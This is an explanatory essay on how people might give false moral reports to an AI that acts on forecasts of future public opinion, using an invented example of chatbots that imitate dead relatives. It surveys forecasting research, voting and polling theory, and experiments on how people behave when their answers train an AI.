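# Strategic misreporting to an AI that acts on predicted moral verdicts

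## What it means for an AI to act on a predicted moral verdict

Strategic misreporting to an AI means telling it something false about one's moral judgments in order to change what it does. The problem arises when an AI decides how to treat something new by predicting what people will come to think of it. This approach is appealing because first reactions to new things are often a poor guide to what people later accept, and a prediction lets the AI act on the later view without waiting for it. But the AI has to learn about people's judgments mostly from people, and anyone who cares about the outcome can exaggerate a judgment, hide it or make one up.

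In an invented example, a government has an AI decide how freely companies may sell chatbots that imitate dead relatives. A customer hands over a dead mother's messages and voice recordings, and can then talk with a program that answers in her manner. The AI picks the level of freedom, from 0 (a ban) to 10 (no limits), that it predicts society will endorse in twenty years.

A *verdict* is a person's or society's moral judgment of an option, such as "this should be allowed". A *verdict forecast* is a prediction of the verdict people will hold later or after more thought.

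### From reports to a decision

The AI starts from *reports*, which are whatever people tell the forecaster, such as a rating from 0 to 10, a vote, a reason, or a guess about what others will think. A *forecasting model* turns these reports and other evidence, such as old surveys, into a verdict forecast, for example "society will endorse level 6, give or take 2". The model includes an *aggregation rule*, such as the average or the median, which reduces many reports to one number or choice. A *decision rule* then turns the forecast into an action. In the chatbot case, this rule simply sets the level equal to the forecast.

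The forecast and the rule for acting on it should be considered separately, because the damage a lie does depends on both. Suppose the level is now 3, honest reports would give a forecast of 6, and false ones raise it to 8. Under the simple rule, which sets the level to the forecast, the level jumps to 8 at once. Under a rule that moves the level by at most one point a year, it goes to 4, 5 and 6 whether or not anyone lied, and the lie makes no difference until the fourth year, even though the forecast is just as wrong as under the simple rule. A designer may also hope for a rule that is *strategyproof*, meaning that no one can gain by a false report, whatever the others report.

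### How well anyone can forecast moral opinion

This matters only because changes in moral opinion are to some extent predictable. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, forecast American opinion on 102 questions, including abortion, the death penalty and the spanking of children. They start from the idea that appeals to harm, fairness and liberty persuade both liberals and conservatives, while appeals to authority, loyalty or purity persuade mainly conservatives. If harm, fairness and liberty mostly favour one side of a question, that side should slowly gain support. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested this idea by giving 375 people short arguments on nine issues. Consistent with the idea, arguments from care and fairness shifted both groups, and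 arguments from loyalty, authority and purity shifted conservatives.

The researchers ask a sample of people a yes-or-no question to find out which side the arguments favour. About a hundred people were enough for questions new to the method. Each person sees a list of generic arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and ticks those that support their own answer, then those they expect the other side to use. For every argument from harm, fairness or liberty, the researchers take the share of people who ticked it for "yes" and subtract the share who ticked it for "no". The average of these differences is the *argument advantage* of "yes", a number between −1 and 1.

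A made-up example is the question of whether companies should be free to offer the chatbots, with one argument of each kind on each side. On harm, 40% tick the argument for "yes" (the chatbots comfort the bereaved) and 50% tick the one for "no" (they keep grief raw), a difference of −0.10. On fairness, the figures are 30% for "yes" and 20% for "no", a difference of +0.10. On liberty, they are 75% and 15%, a difference of +0.60. The argument advantage of "yes" is the average of the three differences, 0.20.

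The forecast then follows from one equation:

logit(future share) = logit(present share) + (α + β × argument advantage) × time

The logit of a share *y* is the natural logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*). Working in logits keeps the predicted share between 0 and 100%. The constants α and β convert an argument advantage into a speed of change, and the researchers estimate them from past trends across all the issues together. With data up to 2018, α was 0.00 and β was 0.24. The paper does not state whether the unit of time is a year or a two-year survey wave, but the changes it reports fit a wave better. If the unit is a wave, 40% now say "yes" to the chatbots, and the argument advantage is 0.20, the share rises to about 52% in twenty years. If the unit is a year, it rises to 64%, so anyone who uses the formula should settle the unit first.

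False reports can distort the equation's forecast in two ways. If opponents of limits inflate present support from 40% to 45%, the twenty-year forecast rises from 52% to 57%. If they instead tick every argument for their own side and none for the other, raising the measured advantage from 0.20 to 0.30, the forecast rises to 58%. Inflating support distorts a two-year forecast just as much as a twenty-year one, but inflating the advantage hardly changes a two-year forecast because its effect builds up over time.

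Strimling and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones, that opinion stays where it is (their main benchmark) and that each past trend continues. They first tested the method on old data from the General Social Survey, a large American survey normally run every two years. Then they published forecasts in advance and checked them against the 2021 wave, which covered 60 of the 102 questions. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from their squared errors.

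| Test | Argument advantage | Past trend continues | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 issues, from 2010 to 2018, on old data | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 60 issues, from 2018 to 2021, forecast in advance | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| The same without 14 issues linked to major events | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The eight-year result is less impressive than it looks because it relies partly on hindsight: the argument surveys date from well after 2010. The advance test is fairer, and in it the method's improvement over predicting "no change" was statistically solid but small. The method predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of the questions, compared with 60% for past trends and 50% for chance. It explained 13% of the variation in how far opinion moved.

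The pandemic forced the survey from face-to-face interviews to the web, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. George Floyd was murdered between the two waves, and the US Capitol was attacked during the second. When the researchers excluded 14 questions connected with those events, the predicted direction was right for 76% of the rest, though they had not planned that analysis beforehand. The lower figure, which includes those questions, is the relevant one for an AI that must act on its forecast, because nobody can exclude the next twenty years' events in advance.

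No one seems to have published a check of the same forecasts against the 2022 or 2024 waves. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest thing, a wider test on past data. It compared argument advantages with opinion trends on 33 issues in 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63. In one glaring miss, support fell for the view that immigrants should have the same rights as citizens, which has one of the largest argument advantages on the list.

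Recent American polls fit the theory less well. In *The triumph of secular individualism*, a 2022 press release from the team's Stockholm institute, the Institute for Futures Studies, Strimling said that almost all moral issues were moving in the liberal direction. Acceptance of homosexuality was a leading example. It has the largest argument advantage in the global study, and the 2021 forecasts on it were among the better ones. But Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 62% in May 2026, with a 21-point drop among Republicans and little change among Democrats. Raw counts in the General Social Survey's *homosex* table may also show a stall. Among those who gave one of the four standard answers, 33% called same-sex relations "always wrong" in 2018,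 27% in 2021 and 29% in 2022, but a change in survey method makes these figures harder to compare.

Acceptance has fallen on more than one topic. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* lists five behaviours, from birth control to gambling, whose acceptance dropped by six to nine points in a single year. These drops don't refute the argument theory, which allows political events to outweigh the slow drift for a while, and Gallup uses different questions from the ones the forecasts were about. Gallup leaves open whether the reversal is temporary or a turning point. An AI that had set a policy in 2022 based on the earlier trend would also be unable to tell, four years later, whether it was wrong.

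For chatbots that imitate the dead, the method has a major advantage because it needs only a survey about arguments, not a history of opinion on the issue. But the Institute for Futures Studies warns in a policy brief that the model does not suit opinion on technology, and these chatbots raise both a moral and a technological question. The theory also treats the arguments on each side as fixed. That is plausible for the death penalty, which people have debated for centuries, but much less so for chatbots whose effects on mourners nobody has yet seen over a lifetime.

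Language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, offer another route, and they are now good at the related task of predicting people's social judgments and survey answers. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked models and people how socially appropriate the average person would find 555 everyday scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average judgment than any human participant. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 could predict how groups in European opinion surveys differ from their national average. The models got the direction right for 79 to 83% of the differences. On questions new to the surveys, their predicted spread of answers would have matched the real one if 3 to 4% of respondents had answered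 differently.

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found that many small or early models captured almost none of the variation in moral views between countries, while GPT-4o did much better. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) found that all nine model set-ups it compared overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris during the 2024 US election, typically by 10 to 15 points, and that web access did not reliably help.

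Progress since then has been fast, but two limits bear on the chatbot case. First, these studies test how well models predict opinions already recorded in surveys, and a model can do that very well yet be unable to predict what people will think in 2046. Second, Strimling and colleagues found that the models' errors were correlated, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first. The forecaster still needs reports from people, who may lie.

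### What counts as a strategic misreport

A *strategic misreport* is a report that differs from what the person believes, made to change what the AI does. *Exaggeration* overstates the strength or extremity of a judgment. For example, the founder of a chatbot company might think level 6 would be right but report 10 to raise the forecast. *Concealment* hides or understates a judgment. A funeral director who wants the chatbots gone might have seen them comfort several widows, but mention no benefits when the forecaster asks about them. People can also invent a judgment, as when a rival firm's manager with no religious beliefs claims to be horrified by the desecration of the dead.

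All three have an *outside interest*, meaning a stake in what the AI does, as opposed to in being paid for accuracy. The interest need not be financial. A believer who really is horrified has just as much reason to report 0 when their considered view is 2. A *campaign* is an organised effort to change many reports at once, and it can spread lies, honest arguments or both.

Many odd-looking reports are not strategic misreports. A student rushing through a paid survey clicks 8 on every question without reading. That answer is false in a sense, but the student only wants the fee. A churchgoer privately thinks 5 would be fine but answers 0 out of loyalty, because people in that congregation are against such things and the survey feels like a chance to stand with them. A widower who answered 2 last year now answers 7 because he changed his mind after some months of talking to an imitation of his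 wife. A grief counsellor who believes in level 3 reports 3, then spends every free evening persuading other people that 3 is right, which is honest advocacy however much it moves the forecast.

Unlike the founder, these people would give the same answer if they learned that the AI was going to ignore them. The founder would have no reason left to say 10, but the student would still click 8, the churchgoer would still want to stand with the congregation, and the widower and the counsellor mean what they report. In practice people have mixed motives, and a person who says 10 often enough may come to believe it.

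Each kind of answer calls for different treatment. Careless clicks are mostly noise. The churchgoer's 0 misstates a private belief, but it may be decent evidence of what the congregation will say in public in twenty years. The widower's new answer is better evidence than his old one, and may be an early sign of how others will react after trying the product. The counsellor is changing what the AI is trying to predict, because people persuaded today may still hold the view in 2046. A filter that discards every extreme or sudden answer would catch the founder's misreport, but it would also discard the widower's new answer.

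The hardest distinction to draw is between advocacy and concealment. Suppose the counsellor writes a newspaper article that leaves out the best arguments for the other side. Nobody would call that lying to an AI, but the case is less clear if the counsellor knows that the forecasting model uses newspapers as evidence of what people think.

### Why a forecast differs from a vote

People also misreport in elections, for instance when they vote for their second choice to keep out someone worse. A tactical vote counts like any other, because ballots determine the winner under the rules and are not evidence about some further fact. A verdict forecast, however, can be wrong, because it has to match what society will think in 2046, when many of the adults will be people who are children now and some of today's respondents will be dead. A report to the forecaster is therefore evidence rather than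 a share of power, so the forecaster can give one person's report more weight than another's, which an election official could never do with votes.

Relying on a prediction ought to help against lying, because a prediction can in principle be compared with what happened. A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but this verdict comes in twenty years, by which time the founder may have sold the company and retired. If the AI is predicting what people would think after more reflection, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, there will never be an actual verdict to compare with the prediction.

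Waiting doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the AI's action can help produce the verdict it predicted. Machine learning researchers call a prediction that changes what it predicts a *performative prediction*. If the AI sets a permissive level, a generation grows up with talking imitations of its grandparents and may come to find them ordinary.

When the AI's action influences the later verdict, checking forecasts against outcomes understates the effect of false reports. Suppose that when the AI sets the level at *a*, the level society endorses twenty years later is 3 + 0.5*a*. If the AI sets the level at whatever is forecast, only a forecast of 6 comes true, since 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. If false reports push the forecast to 8, the AI sets the level at 8, and twenty years later society endorses 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7. An auditor who compares forecast and outcome finds an error of one point,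 though the false reports moved the level by two. In general, if each extra point in the level raises the later verdict by *s* points, only a fraction 1 − *s* of the distortion shows up as error. At *s* = 0.9, that is a tenth. If people come to endorse whatever they grew up with, every forecast comes true and the auditor finds no error, so paying forecasters for accuracy would not work either.

No one knows how large *s* would be for the chatbots. Living under a permissive rule does not always make people approve of it. Same-sex marriage has been legal throughout the United States since 2015, yet Gallup found that Republican support for it fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Publishing the forecast may also affect opinion, separately from the policy. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged everyday moral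 dilemmas, and some of them saw a short summary of how divided or how certain others were, without any arguments. The summaries made people more likely to change the strength of their judgment, but some judgments weakened and others strengthened. So announcing that society will come to accept level 8 might persuade people or provoke opposition. If it provokes enough opposition, *s* is negative and the auditor sees an error larger than the lie.

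Even a perfect record of the outcome omits the most important comparison, because once the AI has set the level at 8, nobody can observe what 2046 would have been like at 3. If the chatbots' opponents had been the ones to lie and had pushed the level to 0, a generation would have grown up without ever hearing such a voice. They might well find the idea as eerie as many people do now, and the forecast that society would endorse a ban would also have come true.

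## Working out who gains from a false report, and by how much

A person gains from a false report if it brings the AI's action closer to what they want. For a simple aggregation rule, a designer can calculate that gain on paper before anyone has answered a question.

### Nine people and an average

Suppose the AI asks nine people to rate the chatbots from 0 to 10, takes the average as its forecast and sets the level to match. Six think the right rating is 4, three think it is 7, and each wants the AI to act on their own view. If all nine are honest, the average is 5, which is too high for the six and too low for the three.

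Now one of the three considers lying. The other eight ratings add up to 38, and an average of 7 takes a total of 63, so this person would have to report 25. The scale stops at 10, so 10 is the best they can do, and it lifts the average to 5.33. One of the six would have to report −5 to bring the average down to 4, and has to settle for 0, which brings it to 4.56. In general, the report that serves a person best under averaging is

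(number of people × level they want) − sum of everyone else's reports

or the nearest end of the scale if the result falls outside it.

Each lie changes which report serves the others best, so they adjust theirs in turn. The table shows the final average when one or both camps exaggerate as far as it benefits them.

| Who exaggerates | Each 7 reports | Each 4 reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
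| Nobody | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Only the 7s | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Only the 4s | 7 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 1 | 4 |

Once both camps exaggerate, no one gains by changing their report. The 7s would like a higher average, but they already report the top of the scale, and a lower report would only hurt them. The 4s have exactly the average they want, so a change by any one of them would move it away from that. The 4s don't all have to report 1, since any six reports that add up to 6 have the same effect.

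The 7s end up worse off than if everyone had been honest, with a level of 4 instead of 5. But a single 7 can't improve the result by going back to reporting 7, because that lowers the average to 3.67. The 4s get the level they want because they outnumber the 7s by enough. An average of 4 among nine people takes a total of 36, and the three 7s can contribute at most 30. With five 4s and four 7s, the 7s could contribute 40. All five 4s would then report 0, and the average would still be 4.44.

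*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) proves that averaging always leads to a single stable result of this sort, whatever levels people want. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) notes that no group can do better by changing its reports together. In a large group, almost everyone reports 0 or 10, and the average settles at the level equal to ten times the share of people who want a higher level. Unlike real respondents, the nine people in the example know each other's ratings, but in a large population the result tends to the same value whether or not people know them.

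If the honest average is 5, strategic reporting can move it only to between about 2.9 and 7.1. Renault and Trannoy describe this gap of 2.1 points as the largest possible, but their formula allows 2.5. Suppose half the population wants a ban (level 0) and half wants level 5, so the honest average is 2.5. Those who want 5 all report 10, those who want 0 cannot report anything lower, and the average becomes 5. People with moderate views can gain the most because they have the most room to exaggerate.

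False reports can mislead a forecaster about how divided people are, as well as about their average view. The nine people's real views are three points apart, but they report three 10s and six 1s. An AI that took these reports at face value would see a society split between no limits and something close to a ban. It might then expect decades of conflict over a question on which most people could accept a compromise.

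Something similar may happen with a French tax that pays for training. Firms can divide the money among several schools and colleges, so the final division is a weighted average of their choices. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution. That fits the theory, though small firms may do this just to avoid extra paperwork.

### Why exaggeration grows with the number of respondents

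Each of the nine people wants a fixed level, whatever the others know. But people can also tell the AI what they have seen. A grief counsellor knows how some mourners fared after using the chatbots, and a funeral director knows how others did. They may agree that the right level depends on all this evidence, yet one may read it as supporting a higher level than the other does.

Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2008) study this situation in *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games*. In their model, each person privately observes one piece of evidence, say a number from 0 to 10, and sends a report to a central body, which averages the reports. Each person wants the central body's decision to match the true average of the evidence, plus or minus a personal *bias*. The founder of a chatbot company might want a level one point higher than the evidence warrants, and the funeral director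 a level one point lower.

In an average of *n* reports, moving the result by one point takes a change of *n* points in a single report. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, split the best lie into two parts:

overstatement = *n* × own bias + total understatement expected from the others

The second part, called *counter-exaggeration*, gives even an unbiased person a reason to lie. If an unbiased counsellor expects the funeral director to understate by 3 and everyone else to be honest, the counsellor does best by overstating by 3.

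With only these three people, the founder wants everyone's overstatements to add up to 3 (three people times one point), the counsellor wants 0, and the funeral director wants −3. The total can match at most one of these, so someone always has a reason to push their report further, until the ends of the scale prevent it. Rausser and colleagues prove that if people could report any number at all, no stable set of reports would exist.

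The same formula shows why large groups are worse. With three respondents, the founder's best strategy is to overstate by 3 points. With thirty, it is to overstate by 30 points, three times the length of the scale, so the founder reports 10 whatever happened to the mourners. Someone with a bias of only a tenth of a point also reports an end of the scale regardless of what happened once there are around a hundred respondents. As the group grows, people with the strongest biases reach the ends of the scale first, and those with weaker biases follow. In the limit, the average depends only on people's biases, not on whether the chatbots comforted the mourners or made them ill.

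Information is lost at the ends of the scale. If the founder adds 3 to everything, a reader who knows this can subtract 3. But the founder reports 10 after seeing a 7, an 8 or a 9, and no correction can recover which it was. The 2015 paper shows that changing the scale doesn't solve this for groups in which the biases on the two sides mirror each other. Once the scale covers all honest answers, extending it by a point at each end makes biased people exaggerate by one more point and leaves the result unchanged. Making the scale narrower than the range of honest answers makes everyone worse off.

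The conclusion that large groups reveal nothing assumes that the central body takes reports at face value, that people's biases differ and are publicly known, that lying carries no penalty, and that everyone calculates correctly. Differences in bias matter more than bias itself. Rausser and colleagues show that if everyone has the same bias, and the decision rule already allows for it, honest reporting is stable in a group of any size. Honest reporting could therefore hold in a large panel of bereaved people who want the same thing from the evidence, but not in a large panel that mixes founders and funeral directors.

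The later paper is also less pessimistic about small groups. It allows for people who report truthfully even though they could gain by lying, and who may be the majority in settings such as online reviews. It also considers questions with several aspects, only some of which anyone has looked into. Rausser and colleagues prove that adding a biased person to cover a neglected aspect always helps if biases are very small, because a slanted report is better than none. If the evidence can range over 10 points and the question has nine aspects, each person's bias must be below 0.28 of a point. With a hundred aspects, it must be below 0.025.

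People manipulate averages when they have enough at stake. The London interbank offered rate, or Libor, was a benchmark interest rate based on banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs. The formula dropped the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. The banks had a stake in the result, and Rausser and colleagues recount that charges of manipulation against some of them led to huge settlements.

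### Why a small poll can be honest

A lie can also move the decision further than the liar wants. *Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) studies people who can answer only yes or no, so they cannot choose the size of their lie. A policymaker polls citizens to learn a fact that bears on a decision. Each citizen has a political leaning and a private yes-or-no clue about the fact. The policymaker's leaning is in the middle of the population. Lying carries no penalty, and everyone knows that the policymaker will interpret the answers sensibly.

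In an invented version, the AI asks people whether the chatbots helped the mourners they know. It starts with no opinion. After hearing from *n* people, it sets the level at 10 × (number of yes answers + 1) / (*n* + 2), a standard formula for estimating a proportion. The founder wants a level one point above what the evidence supports, but has seen the chatbots do harm.

If the AI asks only the founder, who would like a level of 4.33, an honest "no" gives 3.33 and a false "yes" gives 6.67. The "no" misses by 1 point and the "yes" by 2.33, so the founder is better off telling the truth. If the AI asks 98 people and the others are honest, a false "yes" raises the level by only a tenth of a point. The founder then lies because that increase is too small to overshoot the level they want.

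In general, honesty is in a person's interest as long as one answer moves the level by at least twice that person's bias. Honesty therefore requires a poll of at most three people if the bias is one point, and at most 48 if it is a tenth of a point. Morgan and Stocken prove that such an upper limit always exists. Survey designers therefore face a trade-off, because adding respondents would make the survey more precise but also make each respondent less afraid of overshooting.

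Large polls can still be useful. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2008) explain in *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* that respondents can split into two groups. Centrists, whose leanings are close to the policymaker's, answer truthfully, while extremists give the answer that suits their side, whatever they have seen. As the poll grows, centrists become a smaller share of it, but their number keeps rising, so in the end the policymaker can still learn the truth.

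The invented formula shows how both can happen. Suppose people's leanings are spread evenly from 5 points below the AI's to 5 points above, and the AI knows each person's leaning and counts only the answers of centrists. If it counts *m* answers, each one moves the level by 10/(*m* + 2). People are honest if their leaning is within half that distance of the AI's, which is true of one person in *m* + 2. If these are the centrists the AI counts, *m* × (*m* + 2) equals the number of people polled. A poll of 10,000 therefore has about 99 honest respondents, and a poll of a million has about 999.

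This is consistent with the finding that large groups reveal nothing, because the decision-makers in the two models read the answers differently. Morgan and Stocken's policymaker knows that extremists' answers are worthless and relies on the rest. Both models include honest answers, but a plain average gives each of the 10,000 people the same weight, so the 99 honest ones have about 1% of the influence.

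Centrists are also defined by their closeness to the policymaker. Bernhardt and colleagues report that no poll can reveal all the information if the policymaker's aims are far from everyone else's. An AI that leaned strongly towards a ban out of caution, when almost everyone wanted fewer restrictions, would get few honest answers because hardly anyone would share its aims.

Morgan and Stocken propose two remedies. One is *stratified sampling*, which here means leaving out people whose job or other visible characteristics mark them as strongly biased. Rausser and colleagues explain that this both removes bad answers and shrinks the poll, so each centrist has more influence and again has reason to fear overshooting.

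Excluding people with strong leanings makes sense for learning what happened to the mourners, but it is riskier for predicting what society will come to endorse, because those people are part of society. An AI that excluded religious believers for being predictably opposed would get more honest answers, but the answers wouldn't represent society as a whole. It would have to use the small panel for evidence about the chatbots' effects and learn the believers' views some other way.

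The other remedy is to keep everyone's answers and correct the estimate. Morgan and Stocken show that standard polling statistics, which assume honesty, give a biased estimate and a misleading margin of error when people answer strategically. They construct estimates that allow for the lying. For example, if 560 of 1,000 people say that the chatbots helped, the naive estimate is 56%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. But if 300 of them would say yes whatever they had seen and 200 would always say no, only the other 500 answers are informative, and 260 of those are yes. The corrected estimate is 52%, with a margin of about 4.4 points.

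The correction only works if someone knows how many people are in each group. If only 250 people would always say yes and 550 are honest, the same poll gives an estimate of 56%. So a mistake about 50 people undoes the whole correction, and no one can detect the mistake from the answers alone.

Morgan and Stocken also compare polls with referendums on a choice between two policies, and find that voters in a referendum reveal some of what they know even when a poll would reveal nothing. A vote changes the result only if the other votes are evenly split, so a rational voter asks what the facts would have to be for that to happen. Poll respondents have no such special case to consider, because each answer shifts the policy slightly whatever the others say.

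Meirowitz (2005), in *Polling games and information revelation in the Downsian framework*, reaches a similar conclusion about election campaigns in which two candidates use a poll to choose their policies. In most cases, honest answers are not stable. A voter slightly right of centre gains by claiming to be further right, because this pulls both candidates to the right. A poll that asks only which party people prefer still conveys some information. A poll that asks for exact positions and shows the candidates the average can convey the same information, but with every respondent claiming to be as extreme as the scale allows.

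In such a poll, a 10 means something like "I want more than you are likely to give me" rather than "I think there should be no limits". Meirowitz concludes that nobody can interpret the answers without knowing the respondents' strategies. An AI trained on old surveys, whose respondents had no reason to lie, would have learned what a 10 meant to them. It could easily misread a 10 from people who knew it was going to act on their answers.

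Publishing the results gives people another reason to lie. In *What's in a poll?*, Burke and Taylor (2008) study polls that voters see before an election and find that respondents have an incentive to influence how others vote. Honest answers are stable only if the electorate is small and voting is almost no burden.

### When it pays to hide support

So far, people who want a higher level have gained by reporting a higher number. This reverses if the forecast falls when a report rises, as can happen when the AI looks at trends. Suppose it surveys people in 2026 and again in 2036, and assumes that opinion will move as far in the following ten years as it did between the surveys. Its forecast for 2046 is then

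forecast = 2 × second survey − first survey

If the average is 4 in the first survey and 5 in the second, the forecast is 6. Strimling and colleagues' benchmark forecasts, which continue each past trend, work in much the same way.

If none of the nine people changes their mind, honest reports give an average of 5 in both surveys and a forecast of 5. If the three people who think 7 instead report 1 in the first survey, its average falls to 3. Ten years later, they honestly report 7. The second average is 5, so the forecast is 2 × 5 − 3 = 7, the level they wanted.

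They could have reached the same forecast by exaggerating in the second survey. If they report 7 in the first and 10 in the second, the averages are 5 and 6, and the forecast is 7. A point of exaggeration in the second survey raises the forecast twice as much as a point of concealment in the first. But someone whose true rating is 7 can exaggerate by only three points but conceal by up to seven. A supporter acting alone can therefore raise the forecast more through concealment (0.78 of a point) than through exaggeration (0.67).

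Opponents have the opposite incentives. A funeral director who wants level 4 would claim to strongly support the chatbots in 2026 and to oppose them in 2036, so that the AI projects a further fall in support. If the 7s report 0 and then 10, the six 4s can still bring the forecast back to 4, for instance by honestly reporting 4 in the first survey and then reporting 0 in the second. The averages are then 2.67 and 3.33, and the AI extends this rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

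A check for exaggeration would miss this kind of lie, because chatbot supporters in 2026 would be understating their claims. An auditor should instead work out, for every question the AI asks, whether a higher answer raises or lowers the forecast, and by how much. The sign of that effect shows which way people with an interest will slant their answers. Its size, multiplied by the room left on the scale, shows how far one person can move the forecast.

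The supporters lose little by concealment only if the AI waits for the second survey before acting on the first. If it also set the level for 2026 to 2036 from the first average, the supporters would get level 3 instead of 5 for ten years before getting their 7. A company that needs customers now would probably not accept that, though a patient movement might.

### Whether one report is worth falsifying

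An obvious objection is that none of this matters when the AI hears from millions of people. If a million people rate the chatbots, someone who reports 10 instead of 7 raises the average by only 0.000003 points, which seems too little to justify working out which false rating to give.

The usual reply is that lying in a survey also takes almost no effort. Clicking on 10 is as easy as clicking on 7, and most people can see without calculating that a higher number raises the average. If lying takes no effort at all, even the tiniest gain is enough reason to lie, which explains the results of the theorems about large groups.

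Whether someone misreports therefore depends on whether the gain outweighs any small deterrent, such as a bad conscience. Suppose each extra point in the level is worth $100 million to the founder. The 0.000003 of a point is then worth $300, which the founder gains with one click. A widower who would give $1,000 for an extra point gains 0.3 cents.

If neither would lie for less than a dollar, the widower stops lying once there are more than 3,000 respondents, and the founder once there are more than 300 million. Their reluctance to lie stays the same as the group grows, while the gain from lying shrinks in proportion. So even a slight dislike of lying reverses the theoretical result for ordinary people, and large surveys get more honest answers than small ones. The people who still lie are those with the most at stake, and there may be too few of them to move an average of a million reports.

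Formal results also give some support to averaging in large groups. Renault and Trannoy cite a 2004 theorem by Ehlers, Peters and Storcken about choices with more than one dimension. Under certain conditions, averaging is the only rule that treats everyone alike, follows unanimous opinion and meets a weakened version of strategyproofness meant for large groups. Laboratory evidence also gives averaging some support. Renault and Trannoy cite an experiment in which people misreported only moderately under averaging, and Beckett (2013) found that many people rated products sincerely even when it was not in their interest.

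But an AI that affects millions of people can base its forecast on far fewer reports, perhaps only the hundred or so in the argument survey by Strimling and colleagues, and each report then has more influence. If one of those hundred people thinks that every argument on both sides has some force, but ticks only those in favour of the chatbots, the argument advantage rises from 0.20 to 0.21. In the earlier example, with a unit of time of two years, this raises the share expected to say yes in twenty years by about 0.6 of a percentage point. In a country with 250 million adults, that one dishonest questionnaire would add about 1.5 million supporters to the forecast.

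The objection also assumes that people act alone. If a thousand people each raise the average of a million reports by 0.000003 of a point, together they raise it by 0.003 of a point. An organisation that can recruit them cheaply has much more to gain than any one of them.

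## What people do when they know their answers steer an AI

The theory of exaggeration assumes that people notice how their answers will affect the AI and adjust them to get what they want. In experiments, many people behave differently once they know that an AI is learning from them, though often not in the way the theory assumes.

### Giving up money to teach an AI

The *ultimatum game* is a standard test of how much people care about fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

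In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people play 24 rounds online. In each round they accepted or rejected an offer of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the 103 who heard nothing about training. The difference was modest, at about 0.36 of a standard deviation when calculated from the paper's test statistics.

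A second experiment, with 335 people, tested whether people reject low offers only so that the AI they are training will make them better offers later. One group trained an AI that would play only against others. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to play against their own AI, and both groups did so more often than people who weren't training one, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports similar results when participants believed that nobody in the study would ever play against the AI.

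Participants sacrificed very little money. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if the computer picked that round, or 0.6 of a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher. Their result is therefore weak evidence of what someone would do with a company at stake.

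The change in behaviour can outlast the training. After the five experiments reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI earlier kept the behaviour they had adopted for it, which the researchers interpret as a habit. If moral ratings work the same way, an AI that surveys people about the chatbots every year can't treat each survey as independent of the earlier ones.

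Feeling watched may explain part of the effect. In the 2023 experiments, only the people training an AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that the AI was learning from them. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) shows that an audience alone can change behaviour. Its participants could follow an AI's advice on a task, and their pay depended only on how well they did. When the advice differed from their first answer, they normally took it 79% of the time. Those who were told that a researcher would review their use of the AI took it about 7 percentage points less often, and did worse as a result.

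Many people ignore information about how their answers will train an AI. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants decide whether to take part in AI training and whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed to take part without reading, and they behaved like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation had no more effect than a short one. Because people chose whether to read, some of the difference between readers and non-readers may come from the kind of person who reads such notices.

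In the chatbot case, the founder would surely read the notice, but a widower filling in the same form might not. The AI would then receive answers both from people who had thought about their effect and from people who hadn't. If it corrected everyone's ratings for exaggeration by the same amount, it would correct the widower's too much and the founder's too little.

### Changing clicks to suit an algorithm

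People also adapt to what they think an algorithm takes into account. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 of them. After a five-minute warm-up, the researchers told some listeners that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they played each song, and gave the rest no information. The player picked songs at random throughout, so differences between the groups had to come from what people believed about the algorithm.

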